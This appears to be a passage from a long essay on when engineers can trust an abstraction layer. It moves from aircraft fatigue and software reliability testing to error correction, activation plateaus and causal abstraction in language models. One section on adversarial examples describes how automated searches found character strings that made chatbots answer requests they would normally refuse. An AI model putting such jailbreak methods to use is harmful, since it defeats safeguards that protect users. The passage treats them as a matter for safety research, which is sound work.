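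After the Elba crash, the company modified the aircraft to deal with every cause it could imagine. It considered fatigue in the wing but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the Naples crash followed 16 days later. Investigators then submerged a whole Comet cabin in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it split at the corner of an escape-hatch window. They recovered too little of the Naples aircraft to be certain of the cause, but fatigue fitted the evidence. Since 1956, British rules have required cabin fatigue tests to use a cabin that has not already been strength-tested.

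De Havilland knew far more physics than Newcomen, but the steam-engine builders succeeded because they could see most problems early, survive them, and correct them on the next engine. A Comet flew normally for about a thousand flights, then broke up without warning and killed everyone on board. By then the company had built a fleet on evidence from one unrepresentative cabin. To avoid this, its engineers would have needed to know that a past overload affects fatigue at a window corner, which is a fact about the metal underneath.

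Regulators now ask aircraft manufacturers to state the limits of their evidence. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) explains how to establish a *limit of validity*, the point beyond which the engineering data no longer support the aircraft's maintenance programme.

### When the small parts do not matter

Some large-scale behaviour is reliable because most details of the small parts make no difference to it. Physicists call this *universality*. If someone heats a liquid and its vapour in a sealed container of the right volume, their densities become more alike until, at a critical temperature T_c, the difference vanishes. Just below that temperature,

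density of liquid − density of vapour ∝ (T_c − T)^β

and β is about 0.33 for fluids as different as water and xenon. The magnetisation of certain magnets disappears with the same exponent.

The philosopher Robert Batterman, in *The Devil in the Details* (2002), separates two questions about cases like this. The first is why a particular fluid follows the law, which a calculation from its molecules could in principle answer. The second is why such different systems all follow it. More detail about xenon would not help with the second question, because the answer has to show why the detail is irrelevant. Batterman finds this answer in *renormalisation*, a method that repeatedly replaces small parts with larger ones and tracks what changes.

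A simple version uses a sheet packed with a random mixture of conducting and insulating grains in a triangular pattern. Group the grains in threes and replace each group with one bigger grain of whichever type is in the majority. If a fraction p of the grains conduct, the fraction after one round is

p′ = 3p² − 2p³

This is the formula for von Neumann's majority vote without voter errors. If 45% of the grains conduct at the start, only 1.7% of the big grains conduct after seven rounds, and the sheet as a whole is an insulator. If 55% conduct at the start, 98.3% do after seven rounds, and the sheet conducts. Only a mixture of exactly 50% stays the same from one round to the next.

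Near 50%, each round multiplies the distance from 50% by 1.5 and the width of a grain by √3. The size of the largest typical clusters therefore grows as the distance from 50% raised to the power −ν, where ν = ln √3 / ln 1.5, or about 1.35. The exact value of ν is 4/3. Grains in a square pattern have a different threshold, about 59%, but the same exponent.

Batterman argues that an explanation of this kind differs from an ordinary derivation because it shows that many details do not affect the result. One objection is that it still derives large-scale behaviour from the grains and a rule for how they connect. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield has argued similarly that behaviour can be new at the large scale and still follow from the theory of the parts. The objection seems right, because the result depends on facts about the grains, such as that they are mixed at random and affect only their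 neighbours. But Batterman makes the useful point that a few such facts can be enough to derive the result.

Universality also leaves out much of what engineers need. The exponent is the same for water and carbon dioxide, but their critical temperatures are 374 °C and 31 °C, and anyone designing a pressure vessel needs the temperature. Averages over many small parts tend to be insensitive to detail, while failures often start at the worst spot. A metal's stiffness is an average over many crystals, so the MMPDS handbook lists a typical value. A crack starts at a single flaw or window corner, so the handbook gives statistical minimums for strength. Some researchers now apply renormalisation to neural networks, but a safety argument about rare catastrophes is more like predicting cracks than predicting stiffness.

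### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If it does run that long, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate high enough to make this probability less than 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3/T

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
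|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures of airliner systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a given system over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

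Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether developers could shorten the test by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the reliability needed for flight control after 23 bug fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take an average of 340,000 years.

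Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely, because testers can run cases much faster than they arise in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a month and fails at the target rate would show a failure after an average of only 16 days of testing. Tests at that speed would save no time for flight-control software, which handles at least ten inputs a second.

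Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each fix improves reliability less than the one before. In a command-and-control system they examined, increasing the total test time twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

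They also ask what someone should believe after a test with no failures. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability of lasting another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This gives a 50% chance of lasting as long again. In a simple version of their model for observers who do have an opinion, a person who first expects a median life of b hours should expect b + t₀ hours after a test of t₀ hours. To expect a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, that person must already have expected 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

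The same limits apply to behavioural tests of AI models, with prompts in place of hours. In both cases, the 3/T rule holds only if the tests resemble actual use, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a bad input instead of drawing inputs at random.

### Evidence from outside the test

If confidence in a system rests mostly on prior belief, engineers need good reasons for that belief. For physical structures, over-engineering can supply one. A beam that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load, since its behaviour changes gradually with load. This argument has exceptions, as the Comet's overloaded prototype showed. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this argument usually fails for software, where a small change in the input can produce a completely different output and there may be no measure of stress to increase. The Pentium, for example, was no more likely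 to look up the missing entries in its table when it was working hard.

A good record with similar products gives only limited assurance about a new one. If we start with no opinion about a development method and it then succeeds on all n projects, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far too low for a flight-control system. The new project may also differ from the old ones in some important way.

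Evidence that a program has no faults at all is more promising, and proofs and very simple designs can sometimes support that claim. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend treating the probability that a program has no faults, or its "probability of perfection", separately from its failure rate. If engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. By contrast, a program that fails on average once every 100,000 hours will almost certainly fail somewhere in a fleet that flies for 100 million hours.

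Regulators can also ask for less reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that nobody should assume critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough to support that figure, and separate protection systems provide the rest of the plant's safety. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who do only what a standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk.

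Engineers can also start with limited use and expand it as experience accumulates. By the formula above, a product that has run for T hours without failing has a 91% chance of running for another T/10. Expanding slowly limits how many people the first failure can harm, although it does not prevent that failure. This approach works best when failures are minor and people notice them quickly, as with Newcomen's engines, and it is a poor way to look for a failure that could kill everyone.

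A long operating history can provide more hours of evidence than any laboratory test. US telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when AT&T's long-distance network partly collapsed for about nine hours. A recent software update contained a fault that let one recovering switch disrupt its neighbours, which then disrupted others. Because the update had changed the software, much of the earlier record no longer applied.

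In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, so confidence depends more on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They rejected the idea that software has a universal reliability limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also complained that requirements were becoming stricter than the evidence could support. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than that for a plant 20 years earlier.

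### A checklist for a trustworthy layer

The engineering cases suggest six things to look for before relying on a layer. Some of them can at least partly replace an explanation in terms of the layer below.

| What to look for | Example | Can it replace an explanation from below? |
|---|---|---|
| A stated contract | The C standard | No, but the other items depend on it |
| Errors that shrink at each interface | Logic gates | Yes, if measurements cover the operating range |
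| Remaining errors that are rare and independent | Random bit flips in memory | Partly: tests can show that errors are fairly rare, but not that very rare ones are independent |
| A check against the specification | CompCert's proof | Yes, for everything the specification covers |
| A known operating range | An aircraft's limit of validity | Only within that range |
| Someone able to diagnose failures | The Comet's investigators | Only if people can survive the first failures |

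Shrinking errors are a good substitute for a derivation because engineers can measure them one part at a time. A designer who has checked that each type of gate obeys the static discipline can trust a chain of a thousand gates without a theory of silicon. A proof is a derivation, but a person can rely on it without following it, as mathematicians did in November 2026 with the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

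Independence is the hardest item to establish without looking below the abstraction layer. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers could easily conclude that the programs were independent. To avoid that mistake, they would need to know what makes each program fail.

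An operating range has a similar weakness. Engineers can test a layer across the range of every variable they know about, but de Havilland did not know that past overloads mattered.

The easiest item to test in a trained network may be whether errors shrink. Anyone with the weights can change an activation slightly, run the rest of the computation, and measure how much of the change remains.

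## Whether networks clean up their own internal noise

A computer calculates a network's activations almost exactly, so electrical noise barely affects them. The noise in a network comes mainly from interference between features in superposition. If later layers remove this interference, small errors die out, as in a chain of logic gates. Otherwise, they can build up, as in a chain of analog copying blocks.

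### How much interference superposition causes

Suppose each of m features has its own random direction of length 1 in a d-dimensional residual stream, and k of the features are active. A layer reads a feature by measuring how far the stream extends along that feature's direction. An active feature adds 1 to its own reading. Every other active feature adds a small positive or negative amount, typically about 1/√d. These amounts partly cancel, so together they come to

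interference ≈ √k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If 50 features are active, the interference has a standard deviation of √50/64, or about 0.11. Suppose any reading above 0.5 counts as active. An inactive feature then gives a false reading only when interference pushes it up by about 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about three times in a million. With a million inactive features, that is about three false readings per token. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 lowers the standard deviation to 0.08, so the threshold is 6.4 standard deviations away and a false reading occurs about once in 13,000 tokens.

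Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 released sets of candidate directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features. Even with the best possible linear readout, all 40 had more mean-square cross-talk than random directions would, by 0.6% to 20%. Spread evenly, a 20% excess would raise the three false readings per token to about 18. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised model had almost no excess, so most of the excess reflects what the model learned.

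Networks also have to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both French and a question. A simple method is to add the two readings and check whether the total exceeds 1.5. This causes far more errors because there are so many pairs. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, about 50 million pairs contain one active and one inactive feature, and more than 30,000 of them would wrongly register as both active. Raising the threshold to 1.7 cuts these errors to a few hundred, but the network then misses about 3% of the 1,225 pairs in which both features are active.

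Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how many dimensions this method needs when a network reads every possible pair. The answer depends on the threshold and on what counts as success. When k is tiny compared with m, the required number of dimensions is a multiple of k log m:

| Requirement | Threshold fixed at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
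| The average number of errors approaches zero | 16 | 4 |
| The probability of any error approaches zero | 8 | 2 |

A low average number of errors is harder to achieve than a high chance of no errors, because many pairs share the same feature and one bad reading can affect them all. Suppose one activation in a thousand contains an active feature with a badly inflated reading, which produces a million false pairs. The average is then a thousand errors per activation, although 99.9% of activations have none. These results assume random features and inputs, so they don't cover inputs that someone has chosen to cause errors.

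### Networks designed to correct themselves

So far the network has read its features only once, but in a deep network each layer works on the previous layer's slightly wrong results. If every step tripled the error, an error of 0.02 would pass 0.5 after three steps. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that prevents this growth.

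The layer reads every feature and copies each one to its own small random set of neurons, as +1 or −1. Each neuron then rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A neuron cannot round perfectly, so the design uses a staircase built from simple ramps. For a total between 0 and 1, the staircase is

- 0 up to 1/3
- rising at a slope of 3 between 1/3 and 2/3
- 1 from 2/3 upwards

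This is restoration, as in a logic gate. Errors smaller than 1/3 disappear completely, and the gain exceeds 1 only in a forbidden zone between the valid values. The features remain in superposition throughout, because many of them share each neuron.

The layer can fail if the interference reaching a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if three or more active features share a neuron and push its total beyond 2. Hänni and colleagues proved that both problems are negligible if few features are active, the incoming interference is small enough, and m is at most about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 4,096 dimensions, d^1.5 is about 262,000. A network that alternates correction layers with layers that do logic can then carry out very long computations.

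The network in Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) restores its signals exactly. It keeps the noise in each value below 1/4, then sets everything under 1/2 to 0 and everything near 1 to exactly 1, so errors never pass from one stage to the next, whatever the depth. Adler and Shavit also proved that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features of the kinds they studied, although n neurons can store exponentially many.

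Both designs apply to yes-or-no features, and real features may come in degrees. Adler and Shavit's method also needs exponentially more resources as more features are active at once. It is practical for two but hopeless for 50, since 2⁵⁰ is about a quadrillion. Hänni and colleagues warn that their whole way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused." But researchers can test the theory by slightly changing a trained network's activations. If the network corrects errors like this, its output should barely change.

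### Why training might favour clean interfaces

These designs show that restoration in superposition is possible, but not that training finds it. An informal argument that training might find it starts with two electronic components in series, trained together to pass on 0s and 1s correctly. The interface between them is the range of voltages that the first component may send for each bit and the second must handle. A wide range allows the first component to work in many ways, but makes it harder for the second to handle the bits correctly.

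When two components are connected by a given interface, the number of parameter settings that work for the pair is the number that work for the first multiplied by the number that work for the second. If training tends to end up where many settings work, it should favour interfaces that many settings of each component can satisfy. In a long chain, this could mean components that tolerate imprecise inputs and produce precise outputs, like the buffers that engineers put between noisy stages of a circuit.

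The weak point is the assumption about training, which is an educated guess. One objection is that real networks have little freedom to spare, because they can always use extra capacity to memorise a few more facts and lower the loss slightly. A possible reply is that most parameters don't matter on any one input. The parameters that store the Eiffel Tower's location aren't needed to add two numbers, so a network may have plenty of freedom on each input even if it has little overall. Experiments are needed to show whether networks use this freedom to clean up their signals.

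### Activation plateaus

An *activation plateau* is a region in which moving a network's activation hardly changes its later computation. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) looked for such regions by recording the residual stream for two prompts at the last token, just after the first layer. It then replaced the first prompt's activation with a mixture of the two, shifted the mixture from the first activation to the second in 50 steps, and measured how far the final activation moved.

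One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". For much of the way from the first prompt to the second, the output stayed close to what the first would give, then jumped and stayed close to what the second would give. When the prompts instead ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues concluded that prompts with similar meanings probably share a stable region, while dissimilar ones lie in different regions with a sharp boundary between them.

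They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from two families, OLMo and Qwen2. Before training, the output changed almost in proportion to the mixture. The jump became sharper as training went on and was sharper in larger models. The behaviour therefore comes from training and not simply from the architecture. They saw similar results in several other families but not in Google's Gemma, although later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

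In experiments on GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from 2019, each layer flattened the plateaus a little and steepened the boundary between them, so the jump was sharpest when many layers lay between the change and the measurement. The effect accumulates much as it would in a long chain of weak gates. If each layer increased the slope at the boundary by only 10%, 35 layers would increase it about 28-fold.

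Most of the effect comes from the MLP blocks, the blocks of neurons in each layer. When the experimenters held the output of these blocks constant during the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, changed little. The MLP blocks were also more sensitive to their inputs at the boundary than on either side, which is the pattern of gain that restoration requires.

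These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that the network is removing interference, because a network could resist all small changes equally, including those that carry information. A layer that corrects errors has to suppress noise and still respond to features.

### Testing whether features get special treatment

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the output moved past a set threshold. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair, using the median over 30 short prompts.

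Scale each direction so that moving 1 unit along it alone is just enough to leave the plateau. A mixture that moves x along one direction and y along the other then reaches the edge roughly when

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

The exponent p is fitted to the measurements. If p is 2, the edge is a circle and only the size of the push matters, whether it follows one direction or mixes the two. If p is very large, the edge is nearly square, as if each direction had its own threshold. In between, the network is more sensitive to each pure direction than to a mixture of the same size.

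Error correction in superposition should give a p above 2. With p at 2, the response depends on a matrix with at most d independent directions, so it cannot single out more features than there are dimensions. The experiment compared three kinds of candidate features with three controls in Gemma-2-9B:

| Direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
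| Frequently active features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The randomly paired prompts are the most useful control because their directions come from real activations but don't represent a shared concept. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models, and when the experimenters changed the layers, the threshold or the output measure. As they gradually rotated the candidate directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

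The effect is small. To leave the plateau, an equal mixture of two directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along either one. At p = 2.3, the mixture has to be only 5% larger, compared with 41% if each direction had its own independent threshold. The effect may be small partly because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a small artificial network whose true features are known, p was between 3 and 3.4, which makes the mixture 12% to 15% larger. When the test directions were only roughly aligned with the true features, p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for the language models.

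Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer other explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that the network learns, unrelated to superposition. Or the network might correct errors without using fixed feature directions. Natural activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the network might push stray activations back towards it. Under either explanation, the network would treat the candidate directions differently from the controls. A high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

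### When one layer opposes the last

A more direct sign of correction would be a layer that removes part of what the previous layer wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something like this in five of seven model families. Over about 100,000 tokens, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When the researchers doubled what one layer had written, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

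They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the final "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They also found that the next layer reverses some directions almost completely and strengthens others, which looks selective, but they did not test the hypothesis directly.

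Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested whether networks clean up their own internal noise, and the results mostly count against the idea. They replaced what the previous layer had written with a random vector of the same size and ran the next layer again. In the six models where the next layer most clearly opposed the previous one, it reduced random vectors enough to account for 55% to 70% of the effect. Most of the remainder also appeared with random draws that resembled the previous layer's usual output. At most 12% depended on what the previous layer had written for that token.

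The next layer also made no useful distinction between good and bad content. Dam and Gopalakrishnan separated the parts of a layer's output that made the model's predictions worse from the parts that made them better, and found that the next MLP block reduced both at nearly the same rate. To check that their method could detect the rejection of harmful content, they added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the most harmful parts, and the method found it in every model they tried. Their account did less well in the models with weak opposition, where random vectors explained only 40% to 50% of the opposition, which fell short of the standard they had set in advance.

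The cause seems to be the neurons' gate functions. In most recent models, each neuron has a gate that should output roughly zero when closed, but the usual gate functions dip slightly below zero. A closed neuron therefore passes on a small negative multiple of what it reads, and if it writes back along the same direction, it subtracts a little of what was there. The researchers trained one model further while gradually removing this dip, and the cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.18 to +0.02. In an otherwise identical model that kept the dip, the cosine stayed at −0.17. The model without the dip also became somewhat worse at predicting text.

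Shrinking everything along a direction weakens the signal as much as the noise, so it is not restoration. Layer opposition probably does not create plateaus, since GPT-2 has clear plateaus and Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in it.

### Adversarial examples

Even if a network corrects its internal noise well, someone may be able to find an input that puts it on the wrong plateau. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google altered a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed each colour value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, too little for a person to see. The classifier labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*.

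The attack works much like Rowhammer, by making many tiny disturbances push in the same direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change, which makes the total effect on a neuron about 390 times larger than that of random changes of the same size.

Plateaus do not protect against this. A gate that receives a 0 pushed above its threshold will output a clean 1. Similarly, a network that sharpens its boundaries will give a confident wrong answer for an input just across the boundary, as in the gibbon example.

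Tests with random pushes can also make a plateau look much wider than it is, and so greatly overestimate the safety margin. Suppose the plateau's edge is a flat surface in 4,096 dimensions. A random push typically has to be about 64 times as long to reach the edge as a push straight towards it, because most of the random push runs parallel to the surface. In real models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity differed by up to about 70-fold between directions on one measure.

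The interference arithmetic has the same weakness. With 50 active features chosen at random, a false reading requires interference 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who could choose the active features from a million would need only about eight, each overlapping slightly more than usual with the target feature, to push its reading past 0.5. It may be hard to find a text that activates exactly those eight, but the low error rate for random features is no evidence that it is impossible.

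Language models are vulnerable to chosen text as well. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of odd characters that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. Some strings found on open models also worked on commercial ones. Adding text is a larger change than slightly altering a pixel, so a network could have wide plateaus around ordinary activations and still fail. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size to a given input will alter the answer, but the plateau experiments don't prove this.

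### How this compares with a logic gate

| | Logic gate | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Valid values | Published voltage limits for 0 and 1 | No agreed list of features or limits |
| Effect of small errors | They shrink at each gate | They often have little effect after many layers |
| Where gain is high | Between the valid ranges | At the boundaries between plateaus |
| Signal and noise | The gate restores the signal and removes noise | Candidate features get slightly different treatment, but some damping reduces everything alike |
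| Evidence | Every type of part, across its operating range | Averages and medians over samples of prompts |
| Chosen inputs | Designers can set margins for the worst case | Attackers regularly find inputs that cause errors |
| Combining parts | Wiring rules guarantee the whole circuit | No comparable rule for trained layers |

The resemblance is strongest in how gain varies. Many networks respond weakly to small changes near ordinary activations and strongly at boundaries, and training sharpens this contrast. This is good evidence of something like restoration, because a purely linear system could not behave this way. It also somewhat supports Filan's hope that small errors inside a network might behave like a low background error rate.

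The lack of agreed valid values is a bigger problem than the small size of the measured effects. A plateau shows that the output stayed nearly the same, but not that the activation moved back towards a correct value, because nobody has specified one. For a gate, an engineer can subtract two voltage limits to get the noise margin. To do the same for a feature, researchers would need four numbers: the highest reading it can give when the feature is absent, the lowest it can give when the feature is present, the highest reading that the next layer reliably treats as absent, and the lowest that it reliably treats as present. The plateau experiments do not measure these numbers for any feature in a language model.

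## How to test whether a simple description matches a network

*Causal abstraction* is a way to propose and test the correct values that the plateau experiments lacked. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, guesses which part of the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, and tests the guess by changing the network's activations.

### Swapping numbers inside an adder

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Suppose a researcher thinks the network first adds x and y, then adds z, and that a certain group of neurons holds x + y.

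To check this, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records those neurons' values, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values. This is called an *interchange intervention*. If the neurons hold x + y, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

Left alone, every correct adder outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3), so ordinary tests can't reveal what the neurons hold. Swaps can, if the researcher chooses them well:

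| What the neurons hold | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

The swap from (4, 5, 6) can't distinguish the three partial sums, because each of those numbers is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). The swap from (2, 5, 9) can, since a network that outputs 10 passes, while one that outputs 15 fails because it added y and z first. Geiger and colleagues require the network and the description to agree for every pair of inputs. With three digits there are only a million pairs, so a computer can try them all.

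The general definition, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give it, is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple algorithm, and i is a change to the network's activations. The map τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the change. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. In the adder, overwriting the neurons and reading off the result gives 12, as does setting the algorithm's partial sum to 9 and adding 3. The simulation proof for CompCert has a similar form, but it covers every program, while researchers usually test a network on a sample of swaps.

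*Interchange intervention accuracy* measures the match as the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A wrong hypothesis can score above zero by luck. If the neurons hold y + z, the hypothesis that they hold x + y scores 6.7% over all pairs of digits. For a task with yes-or-no answers, guessing scores about 50%.

Swapping gives stronger evidence than *probing*, which trains a small classifier to predict a property from the activations. A swap changes the output only if later layers use what it changed, but a probe can find information that the network never uses.

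### An adder that only partly matches

A network seldom keeps a variable in a separate set of neurons, so researchers usually rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and rotate back. A method called *distributed alignment search* uses gradient descent to find a rotation for which the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained further until it added three numbers perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could find x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, the three hypotheses about partial sums each matched some swaps but not others. The sum x + y did best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right,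 so z can't affect how it processes y.

The hypothesis that the network holds the total got a perfect score at every layer, but this shows only that the 256 swapped coordinates carry everything the answer depends on.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They built a combined description that uses one algorithm for some inputs, a second algorithm for others, and leaves the remaining inputs unexplained. The more inputs it covers, the less accurate it becomes. Anyone relying on such a description would have to treat the inputs it covers as its operating range.

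### Any algorithm fits if the translation is free enough

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition requires the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, causal abstraction says almost nothing. Under five assumptions, some reversible map matches any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task:

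- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network solves the task

The maps can do this because the activations still contain the whole input, however scrambled. If a map is flexible enough, the network may only be storing the input and producing the output. The map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and select an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

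Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps and found that they succeed even where the last assumption fails. Their main language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The team tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched models with random weights almost perfectly, even though these models can't do the task.

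This is a newer version of an old problem in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the states of the two. Critics replied that if any mapping is allowed, almost any system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues describe how many philosophers looked for stricter criteria because of these "triviality arguments".

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

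Too many explanations may meet even strict criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to list its possible explanations.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* first looks for circuits and finds 85 sub-networks that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each one can be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. The paper then starts from two algorithms for XOR and looks for neurons that match their variables. Both algorithms fit, in a total of 159 places, with perfect interchange accuracy.

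The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the other method. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not to one.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. The difference in location may not matter to someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour. Physicists can describe a pendulum with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations and get the same motion. Two explanations are a problem for a safety argument if they give the same predictions on every test so far but different predictions for an input that nobody has tried.

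It is still unclear how often this happens in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but perform the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others of the same meaning can also produce a substantially different circuit.

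### Restricting the maps

The simplest way to address the theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, this made the test much more informative. With a complicated map, the network matched the algorithm throughout training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that they store some in other ways. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular. Another direction in its activations records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but nothing later in the model uses it.

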